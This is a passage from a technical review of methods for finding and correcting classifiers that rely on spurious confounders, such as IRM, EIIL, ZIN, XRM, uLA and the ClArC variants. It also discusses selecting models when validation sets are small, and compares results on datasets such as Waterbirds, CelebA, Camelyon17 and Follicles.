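Every row comes out the same, and the two labels are equally common under both explanations. An algorithm given the pooled data therefore cannot determine which explanation is true, however many images there are. A model that uses colour will fail under the first explanation once the colours change, and a model that uses shape will fail under the second once the shapes change.

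### What knowing the environments adds

If somebody had recorded the environments, the problem would be easy. The causal feature is the one whose link to the label is the same in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a training objective. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. Lin and colleagues write the objective as

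$$R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

where $R$ is the average loss over all the data, $R_k$ is environment $k$'s contribution to it, $\omega$ is the shared classifier and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. The bracket is positive whenever an environment would do better with its own classifier.

Suppose that shape is the causal feature. A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. One that uses shape should be 75% confident in both, so its penalty is zero. For the example, the objective works out as follows:

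| Features used | Average loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 | 0.44 | 1.21 |

With a small $\lambda$, the model still uses both features. Shape alone has the lowest total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

In practice, IRM replaces the bracket with a gradient that is easier to compute, and EIIL maximises the same gradient to find its environments. Creager and colleagues note that IRM has guarantees only under restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments. They also cite a large comparison on image classification in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training. Knowing the environments makes the problem solvable in principle, but a neural network may still fail to solve it.

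### Testing both explanations on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues built an image dataset for each explanation. The dataset in which shape is the causal feature is a standard benchmark, and the one in which colour is the causal feature is new. In the test images, the confounder matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environments given? | Shape causal, training | Shape causal, test | Colour causal, training | Colour causal, test |
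|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the causal feature only | No | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM when shape was the causal feature but far worse than guessing when colour was, because it relied on shape both times. Ordinary training and Learning from Failure relied mostly on colour both times, so they failed when shape was the causal feature.

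The training accuracies illustrate the theory. The first three methods in the table had almost the same training accuracy on both datasets because the two training sets are statistically identical. IRM's training accuracy differed by more than 13 points between the two because it also received the environments, which differ between the datasets.

A causal feature can plausibly be easier to learn than the confounder, even if nobody would want to sort digits by colour and treat their shape as a nuisance. Hair colour in CelebA Blond is probably such a feature.

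### The general theorem

The theorem extends the example to any data of the following kind. The causal features $X_v$ and some independent noise determine the label $Y$. The causal features and the confounders $X_s$ together determine the input, and one could in principle recover both from it. The data come from several environments, but the environment labels are missing. (The formal statement also requires $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$, presumably meaning that the confounder is related to the label.)

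Under these assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that there is always another process that produces the same distribution of inputs and labels but whose causal features include at least part of the original confounder.

With one causal feature, the proof swaps the two roles. It draws the confounder first, then a label from $P(Y\mid X_s)$, and then the former causal feature from $P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$. The product of these probabilities is the original distribution:

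$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_v,X_s,Y)$$

A function with a random number as an extra input can produce any of these conditional distributions, so the new process has the form that the theorem requires. If there are several causal features, the proof swaps only one.

This argument is very general because it does not require the new process to be plausible. For example, the process could be one in which the water behind a bird determines the bird's species. The argument also reproduces only the pooled data, without constructing environments in which the new confounder's link varies. The digit example is more convincing because it includes such environments.

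### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that is guaranteed to work on every dataset, but a method may still succeed on datasets where a particular assumption holds, such as "the confounder is the easier feature". Lin and colleagues explain the good results of earlier methods this way.

Creager and colleagues had already measured how EIIL depends on its assumption. They varied how often a digit's shape matched its label, while its colour matched the label 85% of the time on average. EIIL did at least as well as IRM when shape matched less than 80% of the time, but failed when shape matched more than 90% of the time, because the first model then learned the shape. When they replaced the first model with one hand-coded to use colour, EIIL did well at every setting.

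Lin and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulated data whose confounder matched the label about 85% of the time on average. EIIL raised the worst test accuracy from 25.8% to 49.2% when the causal feature matched the label 80% of the time, but lowered it from 57.3% to 16.8% when the causal feature matched the label 90% of the time. A team that doesn't know the confounder cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

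The theorem also allows an algorithm to find both features. In the digit example, clustering or a captioning model might well pick out shape and colour. A person who knows the task could then say which one is valid, which the inputs and labels alone cannot determine. Methods that show clusters or phrases to a person are therefore compatible with the theorem, but claims that a method needs no outside knowledge deserve suspicion.

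Identifiability matters most when the causal feature predicts the label imperfectly. If the label always matched the shape, ordinary training with enough varied data should lead the model to use the shape, since colour could not reduce the loss further. Delzer and Bender's Squares dataset is probably like this, so the main obstacles there are the small number of minority images and the order in which the model learns the features. But a perfect predictor can also be a confounder, as a chest tube would be if every patient with a collapsed lung had one and nobody else did.

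### When there are several confounders

Even a first model that uses nothing but confounders may not produce useful groups. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, set out two criteria that inferred groups must meet before a method like IRM can use them:

- Falsity exposure: if some information about the confounders predicts the class, its link to the class must differ between groups.
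- Label balance: the classes must occur in the same proportions in every group.

The first criterion was tested on digits with two confounders. The colour matched the label in 90% of images and the position of a small black patch matched it in 70%, while the shape matched it in 75%. A model that uses only the confounders predicts from the colour whenever colour and patch disagree, so it is right exactly when the colour matches. Splitting the data by the model's errors therefore gives one group in which the colour always matches and another in which it never does. The patch, however, matches in 70% of images in both groups, so it looks just as stable as the shape, and IRM has no basis for discarding it.

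With a perfect split of this kind, IRM reached only 50.7% accuracy on test images in which neither colour nor patch predicted the label. Guessing would give 50%, and using shape as well as possible would give 75%. When Chen and colleagues chose the settings on data that resembled the test images, accuracy rose to 63.9%.

Label balance matters because a change in the class proportions makes even a causal feature look unstable. On the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, the ratio of one class to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. Suppose a causal feature is three times as common in the first class as in the second. Counting only these two classes, a sample with this feature then has about a 90% probability of belonging to the first class in one group and 34% in the other, so IRM would penalise the model for using the feature.

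In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, a perfect split by the confounder would satisfy label balance, with 490 images of each class in one group and 10 of each in the other. In the asymmetric datasets it would not, because one group would have 250 images of the first class and 490 of the second, while the other group would have 250 of the first and 10 of the second.

Chen and colleagues designed SCILL to meet both criteria. It sorts samples by the first model's output and keeps dividing them into groups until the output differs little between classes within each group. It then weights the samples so that every group has the same mix of classes. On the digits with two confounders, SCILL reached 62.5%, or 67.5% with settings chosen on test-like data. On sentence pairs in which word overlap no longer predicts the answer, it reached 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ordinary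 training. SCILL without the weights reached 64.3% on these pairs.

SCILL's guarantee assumes that the first model relies only on confounders, which cannot be confirmed from the data. The analysis also assumes that the causal feature and the confounders are independent within each class, which may not hold when hospitals differ in their patients as well as their images.

### Adding time, place or other records

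Lin and colleagues restore identifiability with an extra variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which each sample was collected. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns samples to environments. It chooses the assignment that makes the IRM penalty as large as possible, and trains the model to keep the penalty small. The variable must meet two conditions:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

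$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for every confounder }X_s^k\text{ and some }\rho$$

Here $H$ is the lowest average loss that a classifier can reach using the information after the bar. The first condition means that $Z$ adds no information about the label once the causal features are known. The second means that the link between each confounder and the label must vary with $Z$.

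Given some technical assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the causal features if both conditions hold, and makes a wrong selection if either fails. The guarantee covers choosing from a list of features and extends to linear mixtures of them, but not to neural networks in general.

To show what happens when a condition fails, a simulation gave each sample a position on a map and varied the confounder's link to the label along only one of the two coordinates. The causal feature matched the label 80% of the time.

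| Information used as $Z$ | Worst test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3 |
| The coordinate along which the link changes | 77.2 |
| The other coordinate | 16.8 |
| The input itself | 26.0 |
| The input and the label | 58.9 |

Including the label in $Z$ breaks the first condition, because the method can then put all samples of one class into the same environment. EIIL has this weakness because it assigns each sample to an environment individually and has access to the sample's label.

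Records from real datasets can break the first condition in less obvious ways. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, ZIN reached 66.1% using location but 62.5% using climate. Lin and colleagues say this is because climate itself helps predict land cover. EIIL, which needed neither, reached 64.8%, so the advantage of a good $Z$ was small here.

A hospital's name can also violate the condition, because it can help predict pneumonia even when the model uses a valid sign. Suppose a sign in the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Zech and colleagues' two sources had pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. An image with that sign would have an 84% chance of showing pneumonia at the first source but only an 11% chance at the second.

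### Environments that differ too little

Known environments can fail the second condition too. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes photographs of cats and dogs from two environments. In both, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. One photographer signs 90% of the cat pictures in the first environment but only 10% in the second. Comparing the environments exposes the signature as a confounder, but the background looks as stable as the animal. Adding another environment with the same link between background and animal would not help.

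Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a related result for a linear model with normally distributed features. If the confounders have the same link to the label in every environment, even unlimited data cannot identify the causal features. Otherwise, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

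where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the links differ between them. This assumes that the differences affect every confounder. Doubling the differences then saves as many samples as having four times as many environments. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of causal features selected correctly from 20% to 100%.

Finding the causal feature can also require too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find it but no fast algorithm could. Their proof assumes that a related problem is hard, which has not been proven. These are also worst cases, so the result may have little bearing on ordinary photographs.

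### Conditions that the data cannot confirm

Checking ZIN's first condition requires knowing the causal features, which the method is supposed to find. For example, in the experiment on celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise smiling, gender was the confounder, and $Z$ consisted of other attributes from the dataset. Worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as for ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given the gender labels. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may well depend on the label because smiling lifts the cheeks. That would violate the condition, even though accuracy improved.

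Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecular structures. They object that ZIN's requirements are "unverifiable without more assumptions", and instead assume that every confounder's link to the label changes between at least two environments, and that either the causal feature or the confounder is consistently the more strongly linked to the label.

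The paper says that the assumption about strength resolves the example with two explanations, but this seems wrong. The example already satisfies the assumption, because colour has the stronger link in both environments under both explanations. The paper's method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to changes between environments, and this requirement probably supplies the missing information.

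*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the first condition with one that a team can test. Its method, TIVA, searches the input for features independent of the label and uses them as $Z$. The argument is that a feature independent of the label cannot be an effect of it, and a feature that is not an effect of the label gives no further information about the label once the label's direct causes are known.

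The first step assumes faithfulness, which means that no influences cancel exactly. Without this assumption, the label could affect a feature in two opposite ways and still appear unrelated to it. The independent features must also show how the confounder's link varies, and not every dataset has such features. In the digit example, both shape and colour are related to the label, so TIVA would have no independent features to use.

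Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a test for independence can also miss a weak relationship. With 800 training images, as in Delzer and Bender's datasets, a correlation of up to about 0.07 is hard to distinguish from zero.

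## Choosing among corrected models with few minority examples

Every correction method produces many candidate models, one for each combination of settings and stopping point. The usual rule is to keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which normally have the same mix of groups as the training data. In a symmetric dataset, this rule selects a model that uses only the confounder and is 98% accurate over one that ignores the confounder and gets 90% of every group right. Average group accuracy (AGA) would rank the two correctly, but computing it requires group labels.

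### Group labels in the validation data

Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group-labelled validation images to choose its settings, such as how long the first model trains. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) compares results for several methods with and without group labels in the validation data. In each cell of the table, the first number is the worst-group accuracy (in percent) with those labels, and the second is the accuracy without them.

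| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4 → 66.4 | 55.1 → 54.3 | 72.0 → 67.9 | 74.0 → 67.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 → 75.0 | 77.2 → 53.0 | 70.2 → 57.3 | 50.3 → 42.2 |
| EIIL | 78.7 → 64.5 | 77.8 → 41.7 | 70.0 → 64.7 | 67.0 → – |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 → 71.2 | 81.1 → 48.3 | 72.6 → 65.1 | 64.3 → 51.0 |

Without the labels, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure beat ordinary training only on Waterbirds, and EIIL did not beat it anywhere. The comparison is rough, because Pezeshki and colleagues ran ordinary training themselves but took the other figures from earlier papers. Still, the drops are large. Just Train Twice fell from an average of 76.2% to 58.9%, below the 63.9% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy on CelebA rose from 88.0% to 95.9%, as one would expect if selection without group labels favours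 models that rely on gender.

It is less clear how much ordinary training gains from group-labelled validation data. In the table it gains nothing on Waterbirds and less than a point on CelebA. But *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro et al., 2023) cites a 2021 study by Bardenhagen and colleagues in which ordinary training reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA with such data, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% without it. The size of the gain probably depends on which candidate models the search includes, such as ones stopped very early. If the larger gains are typical, careful model selection alone can match Just Train Twice on Waterbirds.

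More recent papers still choose models this way. For each method they ran, Park and colleagues searched over settings at random and kept those with the highest worst-group accuracy. They write that "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection", including Just Train Twice and ordinary training. Using one rule for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the results then show what a method can do when a team has group labels for its validation data, not when it has none.

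The make-up of the validation data can also provide information about the groups without group labels. In Park and colleagues' coloured digits, colour and class are strongly linked in the training data but unrelated in the validation data. A model that uses colour therefore scores lower on plain average validation accuracy, even if nobody has recorded the colours.

### Combinations missing from training

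Tsirigotis and colleagues argue that these methods also depend on group information by assuming that every combination of class and confounder occurs in the training data. They tested this on photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object, where the task was to recognise the object's shape. The training images included every shape and all six colours, but each shape appeared in only some of the colours. The missing combinations, such as a blue cube, occurred only in the test images. The validation images lacked them too, so group labels gave no method an advantage in model selection.

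The table gives AGA in percent. The last column is Tsirigotis and colleagues' own method, uLA.

| Colours per shape in training | Test images with a familiar combination (%) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 98.1 |

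The three established methods scored about as well as a model that recognises every familiar combination and fails on all the others. This is expected, because they only reweight or resample existing images.

uLA works as follows:

1. Pretrain a network on the training images without any labels, by teaching it to match altered versions of the same picture.
2. Freeze this network and fit a linear classifier on top of it to predict the class. Such a simple classifier can't easily memorise exceptions, so its predictions $\hat y_b$ should mostly follow the confounder.
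3. Estimate from the training data how often each class $y$ occurs with each prediction, $\hat p(y\mid\hat y_b)$.
4. Fine-tune a second network $h$, which starts from the pretrained one, with the class probabilities

$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(h(x)_y+\eta\,\log\hat p(y\mid\hat y_b)\big).$$

The setting $\eta$ controls the strength of the correction, and the model drops the second term after training. Suppose $\eta=1$ and the biased prediction matches the class in 98% of images. The added term is then $-0.02$ for the predicted class and $-3.91$ for the other. For a waterbird on land, $h$ must score "waterbird" almost 3.9 higher than "landbird" to reach even odds, which requires evidence from the bird. For a waterbird on water, the added term already favours the right answer, so learning the background helps $h$ little.

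Tsirigotis and colleagues credit uLA's improvement over the other methods on the robot-arm images to its pretraining. The correction does not explain most of uLA's success there. A version of uLA given the true colours did much better, so the biased classifier had not captured colour well.

Park and colleagues also removed one group from their coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% for ordinary training, 44.1% for Group DRO and 59.6% for their own method. They describe the validation data for these digits as balanced, so they seem to have still used images from the missing group to choose the settings. A team whose data lack a group altogether would not have those images.

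### Selection without group labels

To choose settings without group labels, Tsirigotis and colleagues reuse the biased classifier. They sort the validation images by true class and biased prediction, measure a candidate's accuracy in each cell, and average over the cells:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat y_b}\mathrm{acc}_{y,\hat y_b}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. This is AGA with the biased prediction in place of the confounder value. For tasks with few classes, they prefer the lowest accuracy of any cell. With this rule, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels at any stage. The CelebA result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

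They checked the rule on small photographs in ten classes, using the type of image corruption as the confounder, which matched the class in all but 1% of the images. Across many trials with different settings, the score correlated with test AGA at 0.82, compared with 0.69 when they trained the biased network with class labels from the start. Such a network can fit the training set completely, and as its predictions approach the true classes, the score turns into ordinary accuracy. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77), so the advantage of pretraining is likely but not certain.

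One weakness is that Tsirigotis and colleagues also used the score to decide how long to train the biased classifier. Candidates with different biased classifiers are scored on different inferred groups, so one could score highest because its groups happen to be easy.

A more basic problem is that a small validation set can leave a minority group out of the score entirely. On symmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender's uncorrected model made only two validation errors, both in the same minority group. If that model served as the biased classifier, the cell meant for the other minority group would be empty.

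Pezeshki and colleagues take a different approach in cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which infers two environments and has its own rule for choosing settings:

1. Split the training images at random into two halves and train one network, or "twin", on each.
2. During training, let each twin classify the half it doesn't learn from. If it predicts a different class from the label, change the label to that class with probability

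$$\Big(p-\frac1K\Big)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $p$ is the twin's confidence in its prediction.

3. At the end, put the images that either twin misclassifies, judged by the original labels, in one environment and all others in a second.

With two classes, a prediction with confidence $p$ changes the label with probability $2p-1$, so a prediction with 90% confidence changes it 80% of the time. A twin can't have memorised an image it never trained on, so its errors are better evidence of bias than errors on training images. Changing the labels then removes many of the exceptions from the training data, which makes both twins rely on the confounder even more.

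Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings that leave the most labels different from the originals at the end of training. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels were in the two smallest groups, and the number of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy. XRM also assigns the validation images to environments, so a team can choose the corrected model by its accuracy on the inferred groups.

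Averaged over the four benchmarks in the first table, Group DRO reached 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human labels. With subsampling, XRM's groups did far worse than human labels on CivilComments (44.6% against 71.1%) but far better on MultiNLI (72.0% against 52.4%). Pezeshki and colleagues name Just Train Twice, at 58.9%, as the next-best method without group labels, but their own table lists BAM at 79.8%, so XRM is not the only method to have come close to human labels on these benchmarks.

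Counting changed labels works only if the twins' confident errors come from the confounder. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on the two coloured-digit datasets that look identical once the environments are pooled. XRM with Group DRO raised test accuracy from 37% to 71%, out of a possible 75%, when shape was the causal feature, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was. The count would be about the same for both datasets, so it can't be used to detect this failure.

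Mislabelled images also lead to confident errors, so a twin may get a high count by finding wrong labels. With 800 images, each twin would train on about 400, with only about four from each minority group. A twin that had learned little about faces might make many confident errors for reasons unrelated to gender, and the rule would count these in its favour. Pezeshki and colleagues did not test datasets this small.

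Zhao and colleagues used a simpler rule that needs only class labels. They chose models by worst-class accuracy, which helps when the minority group makes up much of its class. In a symmetric dataset, however, a model that uses only the confounder gets 98% of each class right, so worst-class accuracy is as misleading as average accuracy.

A person can also supply the missing information. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the method in Delzer and Bender's comparison that uses no group labels, edits images until the model changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether each edited image belongs to the new class. The share of edited images that do, called feedback accuracy, determines how long to fine-tune the model. In practice the teacher would be an expert, but Delzer and Bender used a network trained on data with groups of equal size. Their results therefore assume a teacher free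 of the bias.

### Two validation images per group

A tiny validation set is unreliable even when its group labels are correct. In all of Delzer and Bender's datasets except Follicles, each minority group has two validation images, so one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the AGA over four groups by 12.5 points. Worst-group accuracy is even coarser, since a group of two images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

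Suppose a poor model gets 20% of a minority group right. It classifies both validation images correctly with a probability of $0.2^2=4\%$. Among 100 independent candidates of this kind, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1-0.96^{100}\approx 98\%.$$

A good model can also score badly by chance. If it classifies 80% of the group correctly, it misclassifies at least one of the two images 36% of the time. Among one such model and 99 poor ones, about four of the poor models get a perfect score on average. If we ignore the other groups and break ties at random, the rule selects the good model only about 16% of the time.

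A symmetric dataset has two minority groups, which makes a lucky result rarer. A model with 20% accuracy on both groups gets all four images right 0.16% of the time, so the chance of at least one such result is 15% among 100 independent candidates and 80% among 1,000.

Real candidates are not independent, because they start from the same biased model, train on the same images and often differ in only one setting. They therefore tend to get the same validation images right. This makes a lucky result less likely than calculated, but it also means the validation images may not distinguish the candidates at all. If both images are easy, good and poor models both get perfect scores, and if one is an outlier, every candidate may fail on it.

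### Evidence from the searches

Delzer and Bender chose P-ClArC's settings by validation AGA. The search covered 13 positions for the projection, two classes from which to compute the concept activation vector (CAV), two kinds of CAV and three ways of summarising the activations. A full grid would have 156 combinations, not counting the choice of when to stop training.

For each position, the model with the best validation AGA consistently had a lower test AGA, partly because picking the highest score naturally favors overestimates. This did little harm on Squares, where validation and test AGA both peaked right after the first layer. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation AGA also peaked after the first layer, but test AGA peaked after the sixth. Choosing the position by validation AGA therefore gave a model that improved on the uncorrected one by less than a point.

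On Follicles with true labels, the model selected by the rule used a CAV from a linear classifier and had a test AGA of 76.6%. Using the covariance-based CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.

For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender compared the validation and test AGA of the 20 candidates with the highest validation scores, once with true group labels and once with labels inferred by SpRAy:

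| Dataset | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Validation and test followed a similar trend; three candidates tied for first place | The top candidate was also the best on the test set |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | The top candidate did well on the test set | Test results varied widely, with no relation to the validation scores |
| Follicles | The link was weak, but the top candidate was also the best on the test set | No useful link remained |

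The most informative result is for Smiling, where the candidate ranked twelfth with inferred labels would have done about as well on the test set as the best model trained with true labels. Training with wrong labels had produced a good model, but the rule selected a different one that did worse than P-ClArC and Group DRO.

The errors in SpRAy's labels suggest how this can happen. In the group that SpRAy labelled "not smiling, opaque watermark", 80% of the people had a faint watermark. If the validation images had the same share of errors, a model that relied entirely on the watermark would get 80% of this supposed minority group right, although its accuracy on the true minority would be zero. A model that got 70% of every true group right would score only 70% on the supposed minority group.

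On Follicles, choosing by validation AGA with inferred labels was about as good as choosing at random. Even with true labels, some of the top 20 candidates did worse on the test set than the uncorrected model. Some of the apparent mismatch between validation and test AGA may come from noise in the test results and not from the selection. The test set contains a tenth of the 1,507 images, with about a dozen in the smallest group, so a test AGA has a standard error of roughly five points. This objection doesn't apply to Squares and Smiling, whose test sets are much larger.

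### Why fewer settings help

Delzer and Bender also chose the DFR and Group DRO models by validation AGA, but they had fewer options to choose from, so a poor model was less likely to be chosen by luck. For DFR, they fixed the learning rate and chose only when to stop. For Group DRO, they tried five strengths for the penalty on large weights and adjusted the group-size constant automatically. For RR-ClArC, they varied most of the settings they varied for P-ClArC, as well as the form of RR-ClArC's penalty and its strength, which ranged from 0.1 to ten million. In the simplified calculation above, the chance that at least one poor candidate gets both images right is 18% with five candidates and 99.8% with 156.

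The number of settings measures this risk only roughly, because every stopping point is also a candidate and Group DRO often trained for several hundred epochs. But models from neighbouring epochs are usually very similar, so each extra one adds little to the risk.

Choosing the wrong candidate does little harm if all of a method's candidates perform about equally well. But small changes to RR-ClArC's settings could change its test AGA drastically, so a wrong choice could greatly reduce it. Delzer and Bender think the smaller search probably helped Group DRO in particular give more consistent results.

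Fixing RR-ClArC's settings in advance would not solve the problem, because the best settings differed even between the symmetric and asymmetric versions of the same dataset. In preliminary tests, Delzer and Bender also found no substantial difference between choosing by average group accuracy and by average group loss, which is more finely graded but still depends on the same two images.

Five-fold cross-validation would make better use of the data. Each minority group has ten images across the training and validation sets, and all ten would count towards the score. One changed prediction would then move AGA by 2.5 points instead of 12.5. The team would have to retrain the uncorrected model for each fold, since a model can't be tested fairly on an image it has already memorised.

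## Correcting with inferred labels or with none

Delzer and Bender corrected the same biased models twice with each of the four methods that need group labels, first using the true labels and then using labels they had drawn by hand from SpRAy's clusters. Each cell of the table gives the test AGA in percent with true labels, then with SpRAy labels. A dash means that SpRAy gave no usable labels.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
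|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 → – | 64.0 → – | 65.6 → – | 80.5 → – |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 → – | 73.0 → – | 74.4 → – | 74.5 → – |
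| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 → – | 77.2 → – | 77.1 → – | 78.6 → – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 → – | 72.6 → – | 72.1 → – | 81.3 → – |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

### How each method coped with SpRAy's labels

DFR never did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. Using SpRAy's labels instead hurt it most on Follicles, the only dataset on which the uncorrected model still misclassified many of the images that DFR retrains on (its accuracy on them was 81.6%). These errors gave DFR something to learn from. On symmetric Squares, DFR barely changed the model with either set of labels.

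Group DRO lost the least AGA on average, under one point, but its worst-group accuracy (WGA) varied widely. On asymmetric Camelyon17, its WGA was 75.6% with true labels and 38.6% with SpRAy labels, below the uncorrected model's 42.1%. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also ended below the uncorrected model there, at 32.2% and 34.7%, although all three methods had slightly raised AGA. On symmetric Smiling, however, Group DRO's WGA rose from 4.8% with true labels to 40.8% with SpRAy labels, even though only 6 of the 30 images in one inferred minority group belonged there.

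P-ClArC and Group DRO were the only methods that raised AGA in every test, with both true labels and SpRAy labels. On Follicles, P-ClArC did slightly better with SpRAy labels than with true labels, but the selection rule had not picked a stronger model trained with true labels.

RR-ClArC varied the most. It lost 11.7 points on symmetric Smiling and 11.0 on Follicles, where it ended at 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. However, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the same Follicles results but gives 65.9% for the uncorrected model. By that baseline, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels would be a small improvement.

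On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. Better labels cannot explain this gain, because SpRAy's labels differed from the true ones for only three of 1,000 images and were wrong for all three. Sampling error on the 1,600 test images accounts for only about a point, so the rest must come from chance in training and in choosing among candidates. Chance can also lower scores, as when P-ClArC lost 9 points on asymmetric Squares with only seven wrong labels. With one run per cell, a difference of this size between two cells is weak evidence about label quality.

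### The datasets missing from the second comparison

Averaging over datasets removes some of this noise, but the average also needs to include the cases where SpRAy fails. A team that gets no usable labels can't apply these methods and keeps its uncorrected model. The table gives the average gain in AGA over the uncorrected model, in points. The last column counts each of the four dataset versions without SpRAy labels as a gain of zero.

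| Method | True labels, five versions | SpRAy labels, same five | True labels, all nine | SpRAy labels, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 5.9 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| P-ClArC | 13.9 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.4 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 6.7 |

RR-ClArC keeps almost four fifths of its gain on the five versions that have both results, but less than half over all nine. Most of the difference comes from asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17, where it gained 21 and 26 points with true labels. The two CelebA Blond versions matter little, because none of the four methods gained more than 2.4 points on them even with true labels.

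Counting symmetric Camelyon17 as a complete failure may be slightly harsh. SpRAy labeled one of the dataset's classes fairly well, and P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can compute the confounder's direction from one class. But choosing their settings by validation AGA requires labels for both classes.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It relies on counterfactuals, which are copies of an image changed just enough to flip the model's decision. If a model classifies a face as "smiling" because of an opaque watermark, fading the watermark is the smallest change that flips the decision. Anyone can see that the person in the edited image is still smiling, so the edit reveals the model's mistake.

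Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* while working on ovarian follicles. Heatmaps of their follicle detector did not show the expected attention to granulosa cells and gave no hint of what the model used instead. Counterfactuals turned primordial follicles into growing ones by making them bigger, which suggested that the model relied on size. Heatmaps are poorly suited to showing this because they mark places in an image.

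In Delzer and Bender's version, CFKD works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step, on the same biased data as the classifier.
2. For every training and validation image, make four counterfactuals. Each follows the gradient that raises the score of the other class, while the diffusion model keeps the result realistic.
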